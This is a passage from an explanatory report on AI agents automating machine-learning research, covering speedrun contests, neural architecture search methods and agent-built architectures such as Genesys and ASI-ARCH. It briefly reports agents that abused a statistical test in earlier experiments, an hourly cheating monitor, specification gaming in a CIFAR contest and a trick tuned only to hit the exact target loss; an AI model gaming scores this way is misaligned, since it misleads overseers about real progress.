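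The main difficulty was noise. A model's random starting values depend on a number called the seed, and changing the seed can affect the final loss more than a small improvement does. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, a result that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. Eight runs take a lot of compute, so agents screened their ideas with fewer.

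The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself, and most of the best results came from these runs. In 42 the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because the chips' arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. That variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent that knew this could compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller gains without using more compute.

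Weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalization, a useful method, because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retrying an optimizer setting that had failed with an earlier recipe, and Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced an earlier record, after a later change made them useless. When Fable ran out of single changes that helped, it started testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

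Some agents also ran small simulations before using chip time. Muon relies on an approximate calculation, and Kimi K3 used a simulation to find coefficients that made it almost exact. In training, the more exact version was slightly worse, with a loss of 3.289 compared with 3.287, and K3 revised its hypothesis. This was ordinary, competent research, and clearly better than the work of the agent that lost half of its ten hours to an overlong training job.

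The agents also behaved better than those in *PostTrainBench*. An AI monitor that checked every run hourly produced hundreds of reports and found no cheating. But Prime Intellect had tightened the rules beforehand because agents in earlier experiments had abused the statistical test.

### The price of 1%

In July, METR (2026) ran its own experiment on the original timed contest. It gave six models record 78, a training recipe that takes 85.56 seconds, as a starting point and let each spend up to $10,000, including chip time, over five days. For comparison, METR asked two prolific contestants how long their records had taken and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs roughly $2,500.

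The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR summarizes such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would have achieved as much as the agent. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and an agent is better value than a person only below this budget. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labor would have made training about 4% faster.

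The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed $10,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would rise to $14,400, and if they needed $1,000, it would drop to $120. METR thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced a much larger speedup.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code. Some of the real gains were not worth keeping. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected trick froze part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which helps only when the goal is to reach that exact loss as fast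 as possible. Most of the other ideas were "fiddling with knobs", but the maintainer's favorite came from GPT-5.5, which studied the timing of its own runs and rewrote the code that feeds text to the chips.

Opus 4.8 was in both experiments, which allows a rough comparison. It cut the number of steps by 8% on Prime Intellect's optimizer track but cut training time by only 1.5% in METR's experiment. The starting points also differed. Prime Intellect's agents began with a recipe that people already knew how to improve by 21%, while METR's began near the end of two years of work, some of it by other agents. Agents also did poorly in a similar test by the startup Intology, which Prime Intellect cites, recovering less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days.

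Newer models are better at this. METR now tests models on a constrained version of the race, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which it used to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). It later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because Mythos 5.2 performed strongly in the speedrun (METR, 2026). METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

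### Ten specialists and a 16-megabyte model

Parameter Golf is a contest run by OpenAI in which the lowest bits per byte wins. The code and the compressed model together must fit into 16 megabytes, and training may take at most ten minutes on eight H100s. Ning and colleagues ran 900 of their 1,197 trials on this contest, using ten specialist agents.

Their agents started from a leading public recipe and lowered its score from 1.0810 to 1.0722, an improvement of 0.81%. Other contestants had already lowered the score from 1.2244 to 1.0810, a reduction about 16 times as large. In one example of how the loop worked, an agent found a better training objective, but its submission was 2,056 bytes over the size limit. The rejection notice included the exact excess, and in a later trial an agent freed the space elsewhere and kept the improvement.

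Ning and colleagues also tested the effect of the shared log of past trials. In the first 200 trials, agents found 16 improvements with the log and three without it. Without the log, 62% of trials broke the time limit for evaluation, compared with 19% when agents had it, because each new session had no record of how close the current recipe was to the limit. A single general-purpose agent with the log found 14 improvements, nearly as many as the ten specialists, so remembering failures seems to matter more than dividing up the work.

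A second task produced a much larger gain. On a small nanochat model, the agents raised the average score across a set of language tests from 0.1618 to 0.2244, an increase of 38.7%. An agent noticed that the attention code was using a slow method and switched all 12 layers to a fast one. Later trials used the time saved to train on more text. The final recipe used about 11 times as much text relative to the model's size as the original did. Faster attention code alone seems unlikely to free enough time for that, so the original recipe probably left much of its time allowance unused. The agents did well to notice this, but the gain reflects inefficiencies in the starting recipe more than better ways to train a model.

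### How far the speedrun evidence goes

METR names four problems with treating the speedrun as evidence about AI research. One is contamination, where a model may have read about the winning ideas during its own training. This happened in METR's early tests, which began from record 12. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and used an idea from record 14. METR therefore moved the start to record 78 and checked that the models couldn't name later records. Cutting off internet access, as Prime Intellect did, stops an agent from looking up answers but not from using what it learned in training.

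Another problem is that the official history lists only successful records, so nobody can tell how many attempts or how much computing an agent's contribution took, or how much a person guided it. The Prime Intellect and METR experiments largely avoid this problem because they also report failed attempts.

Scale is a harder problem, because many tricks that help a 124-million-parameter model may do nothing for a large one. Muon did carry over to larger models, but it is only one example. Testing agents on larger models also takes much more compute. OpenRSI, an academic project, has previewed such a test. Its planned pretraining task uses models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters and budgets 18,432 H100-hours for each run, about 12 times as much as eight days on Prime Intellect's chips.

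Finally, the speedrun covers only pretraining, the part of AI research with the clearest score. Meta's Mini-Frontier-Lab, released in December 2026, has 29 tasks from the work of a language-model lab, six of them in pretraining. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard of a human expert in 3.4% of its attempts across all the tasks.

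*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November capability update, also covered tasks without automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program could check the result. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing a test requires deciding what is worth measuring, which an agent in a speedrun never has to do.

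### Recombination and invention

Nearly all the agents' improvements recombine or tune published ideas. Ning and colleagues describe their agents' work this way, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs. Some of the recombination is clever. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly, in which Fable began training on small pictures and enlarged them later. This trick is standard in contests that use the larger ImageNet collection, but nobody had used it in the public history of this contest. Fable came up with some form of it in four of five runs.

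Most human progress in the speedrun also came from recombination. Imported and adapted ideas together made training about 20 times faster, while inventions made it another 1.6 times faster. METR estimates that an original idea took about eight times as many hours per 1% of speedup as an imported one. An agent that only recombines ideas can therefore still take over a large share of this kind of work, particularly on a training recipe that experts haven't yet optimized.

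The contests may also discourage originality. An agent that gets a score every few minutes can make steady progress with small, safe changes, and a new method often looks bad until somebody has tuned it. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the setup or from the models. Its explicit test of novelty, in the spring, used models that Fable 5 has since far outperformed. So far, though, no agent in these experiments has produced anything like Muon, which began as an entry in a contest for tiny models and was later used to train some of the largest open ones.

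## What did architecture search achieve before language-model agents?

Researchers were automating network design for years before language models could write working code. Their method, neural architecture search, tests networks built from options that people define in advance. On small benchmarks it matched and sometimes slightly beat the best hand-designed networks, but random sampling from the same options often did nearly as well. Its clearest practical success came later, when NVIDIA used it to make trained language models faster.

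### Three parts

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides each architecture search method into three parts. The search space is the set of networks the method can produce. The search strategy determines which of them to try next. Performance estimation is how the method judges a candidate. The obvious way to do this, training the candidate fully and testing it, also takes the most compute.

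For image recognition, most researchers soon settled on searching for one block of operations, called a cell, and stacking copies of it in a layout they chose themselves. This left far fewer choices to explore. Elsken and colleagues warned that building in human knowledge makes a search easier but may also prevent it from finding anything that people don't already know. An AI agent that can rewrite any line of the training code isn't limited to a predefined set of options.

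### 800 chips and a controller

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) made architecture search popular. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to train a small network, the controller, to write descriptions of image classifiers one item at a time, starting with the height, width and number of filters in the first layer, then the same for the second, and so on. A program built and trained each classifier, then tested it on 5,000 images kept out of its training data. The controller's reward was based on the classifier's accuracy on those images.

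The image search tested 12,800 networks, using 800 chips at once. Elsken and colleagues say it took three to four weeks, which comes to roughly 17,000 to 22,000 chip-days. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the best network it found got 4.47% of the test images wrong. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, and the error fell to 3.65%. A comparable hand-designed network had an error of 3.74%, and the best hand-designed network had an error of 3.46%.

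People still did some of this work by hand. Zoph and Le chose where to put two layers that shrink the image, and after the search they tuned the learning rate and several other settings. In an earlier version, they also let the controller choose how far each filter moves at each step, and the error rose from 5.50% to 6.01%. The larger search space contained more good networks but was harder to search.

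They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that an older type of language model applies to each word in turn. There were about 6 × 10^16 possible cells, and the controller could try at most 15,000. The best model reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a small collection of text, compared with a previous record of 66.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.06. But the new model had 54 million parameters, while the old one had 24 million. A version with 25 million scored 64.0, so only a little over half of the gain remained when the models were about the same size.

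Zoph and Le added the cell to TensorFlow, Google's public machine-learning library. Language modeling soon moved to the transformer, which people had designed by hand. The controller could not have found the transformer, because its options for combining numbers inside a recurrent cell didn't include attention.

### Evolution, from image classifiers to transformers

An evolutionary search keeps a population of designs. At each step, the program picks a promising design, makes a random change such as adding a layer, trains the result and adds it to the population. Some versions then remove the worst design, and others remove the oldest. Evolutionary search did not take less compute than reinforcement learning. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) lists 3,150 chip-days for a well-known evolutionary search and 2,000 for a later reinforcement-learning search by Zoph and others.

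Researchers then applied evolutionary search to the transformer itself, which led to the Evolved Transformer in 2019 and Primer in 2021. *Primer* (2021) reports that, on the task used for the search, the new network needed less than half the training compute of an ordinary transformer to reach the same quality. The gain was equally large with other code and other data.

Two of the changes helped most consistently. One squares the output of the function that the network uses to replace negative numbers with zero. The other adds a small convolution to attention, mixing each token's information with that of its close neighbors. The recommended version, Primer-EZ, is an ordinary transformer with only these two changes, and engineers can add both by hand. The useful product of an elaborate search was therefore two small edits that people picked out afterwards. Even so, this is probably the period's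 best result for base models, because it made training from scratch cheaper.

### DARTS: one network that contains all the candidates

Reinforcement learning and evolution both use a lot of compute because they train each candidate architecture separately. Liu and colleagues avoided these separate runs by training one large network that contains all the candidate operations.

Suppose a connection in the network could use any of several operations. DARTS runs all of them and takes a weighted average of the results. Each operation o has a score α(o), and its share of the average is

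share of o = exp(α(o)) / Σ exp(α)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. With three operations scored 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the scores can change by small amounts, the training program can adjust them by gradient descent, the same method that it uses for the network's weights.

This gives an optimization problem with two levels:

minimize over α: L_val(w*(α), α)

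where w*(α) = the weights w that minimize L_train(w, α)

L_train is the loss on the training data, and L_val is the loss on held-out data. The second line defines the best weights for each architecture as those that minimize L_train. The first line defines the best architecture as the one that, with those weights, has the lowest L_val.

Solving this exactly would mean training the network to completion before every small change to α. Liu and colleagues take a single training step instead and treat the result as if training were complete:

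w*(α) ≈ w − ξ × (gradient of L_train with respect to w)

where ξ is the size of the step. The program adjusts α using this estimate, then updates w, and repeats.

The DARTS paper gives a toy example, with one weight w and one architecture score α, that shows why the two levels of optimization matter. The training loss is (w − α)², so full training makes w equal to α. The validation loss, αw − 2α + 1, then becomes (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. But if the search treats w as fixed whenever it adjusts α, it follows a slope of w − 2 and doesn't stop until w reaches 2. It ends at α = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. Accounting for one training step of size ξ = 0.5 gives the right answer, because that step completes the training in this example.

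When the search ends, the researchers keep the operations with the highest scores, throw away the weights and train the resulting network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, this network had an error of 2.76%, close to the best evolutionary result of 2.55%. The search took a few chip-days and used about a thousandth of the computing of the evolutionary search. However, because each operation learns as part of a mixture, its score may be a poor guide to how well it works alone.

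### Random sampling did nearly as well

A search method should at least beat picking networks at random from the same space. Zoph and Le made this comparison, and their controller outperformed random search. But the margins were often small. Elsken and colleagues describe one study on CIFAR-10 in which random search had an error of about 4%, while evolution and reinforcement learning both reached about 3.5%. In another, random search had an error of 3.9% and evolution 3.75%.

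In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) suspected that even these comparisons were unfair to random search, because each random network usually got a full training run, which left budget for only a few. They used early stopping, which trains many random networks briefly, drops the weak ones and spends the rest of the budget on the others. With about as much computing as DARTS, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On the text benchmark, its perplexity was 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS, though DARTS still did better than both methods.

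Random sampling combined with the shared weights of DARTS, in the same search space, set a new record for architecture search on text and roughly equaled DARTS on images. Most of the value of DARTS therefore seems to come from its search space and its way of judging candidates with little compute, and not much from the two-level optimization.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods. None was exactly reproducible because all lacked the random seeds, and many also lacked code or a record of how the final network had been tuned. The title of another 2019 paper, *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, suggests that other researchers had similar complaints.

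Random sampling worked so well because people had already done much of the design. Their search spaces contained mainly operations known to work, arranged in patterns known to train well, so almost every option was good and choosing carefully among them couldn't add much. A random network with an error of about 4% was better than nearly all the networks that Zoph and Le had listed for comparison in 2016.

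Part of that improvement also came from better training recipes. Liu and colleagues list the evolved design AmoebaNet-A with an error of 3.34% without cutout and 3.12% with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. That 0.22-point difference is larger than the 0.15-point gap between evolution and random search in the second study above. A new architecture with a well-tuned recipe can easily beat an old one with a worse recipe, which makes the new architecture look better than it is. Agents that change the network and the training settings together raise the same problem.

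### Puzzle: replacing the parts of a finished model

Pretraining thousands of large language models to compare their architectures would cost too much, so NVIDIA's researchers started from a trained model and replaced parts of it. This approach falls between fine-tuning and pretraining.

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. The search allowed six versions of the attention part and nine of the feed-forward part, so there were 54 combinations for each layer and about 10^138 possible models. For each part, some versions were smaller copies of the original, one replaced it with a single matrix multiplication, and one left it out.

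First they trained the replacement parts. Each one received the same input as the original part and learned to imitate its output, which took only about a billion tokens. They trained the attention and feed-forward versions separately, so they needed at most 15 parts per layer instead of 54.

Next they measured how much time and memory each part used on the chip that would run the model. To judge quality, they put one replacement at a time into the otherwise unchanged model and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved away from the original's. The search program estimated the damage to a complete design by adding up the damage from its parts:

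estimated damage = Σ (damage from each replacement on its own)

An optimization program then chose a version of each layer to minimize this sum within limits on memory, speed and delay. The search took seconds because it never ran a complete candidate.

The sum leaves out how errors in one layer can affect the next. Bercovich and colleagues dealt with this by training the assembled model on 45 billion tokens to match the original's predictions and internal signals. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the new model scored 78.4% before this training and 80.2% after, compared with 81.7% for the original. The new model has 51 billion parameters. It kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy across all their benchmarks and produced up to 2.17 times as much text per chip.

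In Puzzle, search clearly beat random selection. A model assembled at random from the same trained parts, and running at the same speed, kept 86.6% of the original model's score after 10 billion tokens of further training, while the model found by search kept 98.6%. Puzzle's options range from keeping the original part to removing it, so a careless choice does far more harm than in the image-recognition search spaces.

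NVIDIA has kept using such methods. Bercovich and colleagues describe a version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama that became the basis of a released 253-billion-parameter model. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes how NVIDIA reduced a 120-billion-parameter model to 74 billion. A small added network learned which parts to keep while the remaining weights learned to imitate the larger model.

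### PostNAS: replacing attention

Puzzle mostly removes or shrinks parts of a model. *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a method called PostNAS to replace most of a model's full attention with linear attention. Full attention, the ordinary kind, stores information about earlier tokens in a cache that grows with the text. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, which makes it much faster on long texts but worse at looking up details.

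They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They kept its feed-forward weights and froze them during the search, so that only the attention parts changed. The work had four steps:

1. They found the layers that most needed full attention. They gave every layer both kinds of attention, trained random combinations of the two, and then searched for the best places to keep the full kind. Only two or three layers mattered much for looking things up. The final model has full attention in two of its 28 layers and attention to nearby tokens only in another two.
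2. They compared existing types of linear attention for the other 24 layers. Of the five that they trained, one called Gated DeltaNet did best overall.
3. They designed a new version, JetBlock, which adds a convolution whose weights depend on the input.
4. They tried nine combinations of sizes for the new attention parts while holding the cache constant, since its size largely determines speed on long texts.

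People, rather than a search program, designed JetBlock, and it helped less than the choice of sizes. JetBlock raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 56.3 and the mathematics score from 32.3 to 32.8. The new sizes raised them to 58.1 and 34.9, partly by adding parameters.

After the search, Gu and colleagues trained the model on 50 billion tokens with the feed-forward weights still frozen, and then trained all the weights on another 350 billion. The table gives accuracy in percent, and speed on one H100 with texts of 64,000 tokens:

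| Model | Tokens per second | MMLU | Mathematics | Retrieval | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (starting model) | 241 | 59.5 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 61 | 60.3 | 42.3 | 76.1 | 58.9 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 2,885 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 74.2 | 59.5 |

Jet-Nemotron's advertised speedup of 47 times is relative to Qwen3. It is about 12 times as fast as the model it came from. Its advantage over Qwen3 in generating text grows with context length, from 15.6 times as fast with 4,000 tokens to 53.6 times as fast with 256,000.

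Much of the gain in accuracy came from the extra training data, which included more mathematics and code. Gu and colleagues continued training the original Qwen2.5 on the data from their second stage, and Jet-Nemotron beat the resulting model by 2.6 points in mathematics, compared with 11 points in the table, and by 1.9 to 2.9 points elsewhere. The new architecture seems to have made the model much faster and perhaps slightly more accurate.

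### What conversion saves and what it hides

Conversion takes little enough compute that researchers can test ideas on a model of useful size. Puzzle's final training used 45 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 15 trillion used to train the original Llama. In PostNAS, each candidate took 50 billion tokens and about 620 chip-hours. Pretraining a two-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 8,300 chip-hours, using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The whole PostNAS search took about 10,000 chip-hours, and the final training took another 8,000.

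Nearly all the ability of a converted model comes from the old weights. Bercovich and colleagues showed this by giving the original Llama architecture random weights and training it for 10 billion tokens. It scored 23.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. The same architecture had produced an excellent model after 15 trillion tokens, so a short run from scratch is a very poor test of an architecture. A short conversion is more a test of how well a new part fits into an old model than of the architecture itself.

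PostNAS doesn't measure how well a new design would learn from scratch. Its frozen feed-forward weights were trained alongside full attention, so the test favors replacements that behave like full attention. A design that needs quite different feed-forward weights could fail the test and still make a better base model. Converting a trained model also skips early training, when a new architecture may be unstable or slow to learn, and doesn't measure how the design's advantage changes with more training compute.

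Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their designs might not be the best for training from scratch. They argue that conversion is still a good filter, because a design that fails after conversion is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining. Their only cited support is a 2018 paper on image classifiers, which is weak evidence. Conversion is probably better at finding improvements to the transformer that need little compute than at finding an architecture to replace it.

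### Liquid AI trained its candidates

Some companies have searched for architectures to pretrain. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that one design found by search beat every 500-million-parameter model it was compared with by at least 1.2 points on common-sense questions. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a fuller account of a search for models that run on phones and laptops.

The company's search space included full attention, several kinds of linear attention, and short convolutions like Primer's. The company trained the candidates on a reference data set and scored them on more than 50 internal tests. It also ran them on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor to measure speed and memory use, and rejected any that exceeded the limits. It kept the remaining designs that no other candidate beat on quality, speed and memory all at once.

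The winning design was simpler than many recent human designs. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, ten of the 16 layers use short convolutions and six use attention. Adding linear attention didn't improve overall quality within the same speed and memory limits, and usually made the model slower or larger. Liquid AI pretrained a family of models with this layout, from 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, on 10 to 12 trillion tokens and released the weights. On a newer Samsung phone, the 1.2-billion-parameter model generated 70 tokens per second after a short prompt, compared with 55 for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Google's Gemma-3-1B was slightly slower than Liquid AI's model in that test but faster with a longer prompt.

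The PostNAS and Liquid AI searches thus led to different conclusions about linear attention. The difference could come from the hardware, since PostNAS targeted long texts on a data-center chip and Liquid AI targeted single users on a phone. It could also come from the starting point, because PostNAS had to replace attention in a model already trained with it.

Liquid AI's earlier evolutionary system, described in *STAR* (2024), judged quality by perplexity and efficiency by cache size. The company found that neither reliably predicted results on real tasks or speed and memory use on real devices. Switching to direct measurements made much more difference than changing the search space or the search method. Liquid AI reports no comparison with random sampling, so it is unclear how much its search strategy contributed.

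## Can AI agents design new architectures?

AI agents can write new architectures that train properly and roughly match good human designs in small models. A few are probably slightly better, but it is hard to tell by how much, because these projects test hundreds of candidates and report the best ones, whose scores are usually partly due to luck. Nearly all the designs combine mechanisms people had already published.

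### Linear attention

Much of this work concerns linear attention, the faster substitute for ordinary attention that Jet-Nemotron uses. In ordinary attention, the network compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a table of fixed size, a matrix S. For each token, the network computes a key k (a label), a value v (the information to store under that label) and a query q (what to look up). It adds the new entry to the table and then reads from it:

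S ← S + v kᵀ

output = S q

The table has limited room, so entries with similar keys blur together. DeltaNet, a human design, reduces this problem by checking what the table already holds under the key and storing only the difference:

S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

Here β controls how much of the old entry the network overwrites. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, also shrinks the whole table by a learned factor before each update, so old information fades. Mamba2 shrinks the table too, but does not overwrite individual entries. Gated DeltaNet is now widely used. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 among the models that include it, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer.

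### Genesys: a research group made of agents

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys, a system in which agents propose, review, write and test architectures. Each design is the code for one block, which the model repeats to form its layers. Genesys stores each block as a tree of units, such as attention and feed-forward units. All units have the same input and output types, so an agent can replace one without rewriting the others.

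The search started from five human designs: an ordinary transformer (GPT), Mamba2, RetNet, RWKV and TTT. To make a new design, an agent changes one unit of an existing design (75% of the time), combines units from two designs (20%) or starts from scratch (5%). It first writes a proposal, using web searches and a library of 297 papers. A second agent compares the proposal with earlier ones and scores it, and only proposals above a certain score go ahead. Other agents then plan the code, write it and rate it. An ordinary program checks that the design runs, trains stably and doesn't give the model access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

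The agents write one unit at a time because a single wrong unit makes the whole block fail. Suppose a block has eight units and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time. It would get all eight right in about 6% of attempts (0.7⁸), so writing whole blocks would take about 17 attempts on average, or 139 units of code. If the agent keeps the correct units and rewrites only the failures, it needs to write about 11 units (8/0.7). Cheng and colleagues tested the unit-by-unit approach on 100 proposals. The full system produced valid code for 92% of them, compared with 73% when agents wrote whole blocks and 30% without the checking program. Asking a language model directly for the design had a success rate about 86 percentage points below the full system's.

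Genesys tests many designs in tiny models and only a few in larger ones. The plan allowed 1,000 trials of models with 14 million parameters trained on 0.7 billion tokens, fewer at each larger size, and only five with 350 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, one of the largest trials takes about 1,800 times as much compute as one of the smallest. The agents produced 1,162 designs, of which 1,062 got through pretraining and testing.

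Seeing test results helped the agents. Over the first 500 designs, the average score of the current population rose by 5.9 points, compared with 1.7 when the agents chose designs to build on without seeing results.

The final comparison used the five best new designs and five human ones, all with 350 million parameters. The scores are averages over nine language benchmarks, in percent:

| Human design | Average | Genesys design | Average |
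|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 61.78 | GeoGate | 61.81 |
| Mamba2 | 61.45 | HMamba | 60.61 |
| RWKV | 61.14 | HippoVQ | 59.80 |
| RetNet | 59.78 | SRN | 59.57 |
| TTT | 59.71 | VQH | 59.05 |

Cheng and colleagues say that their designs beat the human ones on six of the nine benchmarks. This count compares the best of the five new designs on each benchmark with the best of the five human designs. Each new design supplies at least one of the six wins, so the count doesn't show that any single design beats the human ones on six benchmarks. If the two groups were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each benchmark, and the new designs would win six or more about a quarter of the time.

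GeoGate, a transformer with a modified form of attention, leads GPT by 0.03 points on the average of nine benchmarks. One of these, WNLI, has only 71 questions, so a single answer there changes the average by 0.16 points, more than GeoGate's whole lead. The new designs as a group scored 0.6 points lower than the human ones. Genesys showed that agents can produce many different working architectures, and that the best of them are about as good as a transformer at this size.

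### ASI-ARCH: 1,773 experiments on DeltaNet

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system with three kinds of agent and a shared memory. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that the researchers call state of the art. The project took about 20,000 chip-hours.

The researcher proposes each new design by starting from one of the ten best so far, with four others ranked between 11th and 50th as references. It writes the code and the reasoning behind it in a single step. A language model then compares the idea with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects near-duplicates. Another check looks for faults in the code, including any that let the model see later tokens when predicting the next one.

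The engineer trains the model. If the code crashes, a debugging agent gets the error log and tries to fix the code. A monitor stops any run that is less than half as fast as DeltaNet. The system also throws out any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that such a large gain means the model has access to the answers.

The analyzer writes a report on each experiment, comparing the design with its closest relatives to work out which change made the difference. This avoids running a separate experiment for every component.

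The memory holds all past experiments and about 150 notes from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. After each experiment, the system uses the analyzer's description of the design's weaknesses as a search query and gives the researcher the three notes that match best.

This specialized setup seems to help. Xu and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for evolving code, giving both the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH produced a usable design in 37.4% of its attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve. ASI-ARCH also reached a clearly lower best loss.

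### A score that is one-third opinion

ASI-ARCH ranks its designs by this formula:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement in benchmarks) + judge's score]

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts each improvement to a number between 0 and 1. It flattens at the top, so a very large gain scores only slightly higher than a large one. The judge is a language model that rates each design from 1 to 10 for qualities such as efficiency, elegance and novelty. Its instructions give DeltaNet a 5 and Gated DeltaNet a 10, and the system converts a rating r to (r − 1)/9. If the judge gives a design 8 instead of 5, the design's fitness rises by 0.11, regardless of how well it trains.

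The judge's ratings counted for more as the search went on. After about 900 experiments, the best designs had reached the flat part of the curve, so further measured gains hardly changed their fitness. Xu and colleagues intended this, hoping it would lead to more principled and varied designs. They point out that the judge's ratings kept rising throughout, but the ratings would also keep rising if the search were simply selecting designs that appeal to a language model.

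### What "state of the art" means here

The candidates went through three stages:

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | |

All 105 designs that passed the second stage had a lower training loss and a higher average benchmark score than Gated DeltaNet. This is a much narrower achievement than "state of the art" suggests, because the models were trained on only about three tokens per parameter, instead of the usual 20 or so, and the comparison didn't include full attention.

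The first stage also seems to have been easy, since 76% of the candidates passed. Xu and colleagues emphasize that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and they take this to mean that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But a system that learned nothing would also show linear growth if a fixed share of its candidates beat a fixed baseline.

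### Selection by luck

Suppose 1,000 designs are all equally good. Their measured scores will still differ, because each model starts from different random numbers and each benchmark has a limited number of questions. The design with the highest score will look much better than average purely by chance. If luck follows a bell curve, the expected lead of the top scorer is:

| Number of equal candidates | Expected lead of the top scorer over the average |
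|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If a researcher tests one design and it scores 3.2 standard deviations above average, that is strong evidence that the design is good, since luck alone produces such a score only about once in 1,500 tries. But if the researcher tests 1,000 designs, we should expect the best one to score about that high even if none of them is any good.

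Real designs do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. A simple estimate is

expected real lead = measured lead × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(luck))

where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and luck vary equally, half of the winner's lead will disappear when somebody tests it again. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, but the score that got it chosen is too high. The remedy is to retest the winners with new starting values and new questions.

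The same problem affects other systems in which AI repeatedly changes something and keeps what works. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes an agent that improved partly by deciding whether to keep or undo changes. When the agent simply reran tasks, its success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% on those selected because it had failed them, and fell from 100% to 92.9% on those it had always solved. Comparing new results with the ones used to select the tasks would therefore have been misleading, reversing 22 of 60 decisions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that a model's score on school arithmetic varied between 61.0% and 64.3% from run to run with identical instructions.

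ASI-ARCH's first stage used 500 questions from each benchmark. At 40% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 2.2 points on one benchmark and about 0.8 on an average of seven. By this estimate, the luckiest of 1,000 equal designs would look about 2.7 points better than average. (The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because if all the designs answer the same questions, some of the error cancels out.)

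The published results for the 105 designs fit this explanation. In the smallest models, the ten designs with the highest benchmark scores beat Gated DeltaNet by an average of 3.0 points. With 340 million parameters, the same ten beat it by an average of 1.35 points, which is also the average for all 105. Among these designs, a top score in the first stage therefore did not predict which would do best in the second. The comparison leaves out all the designs that failed, so it slightly understates how useful the first stage was.

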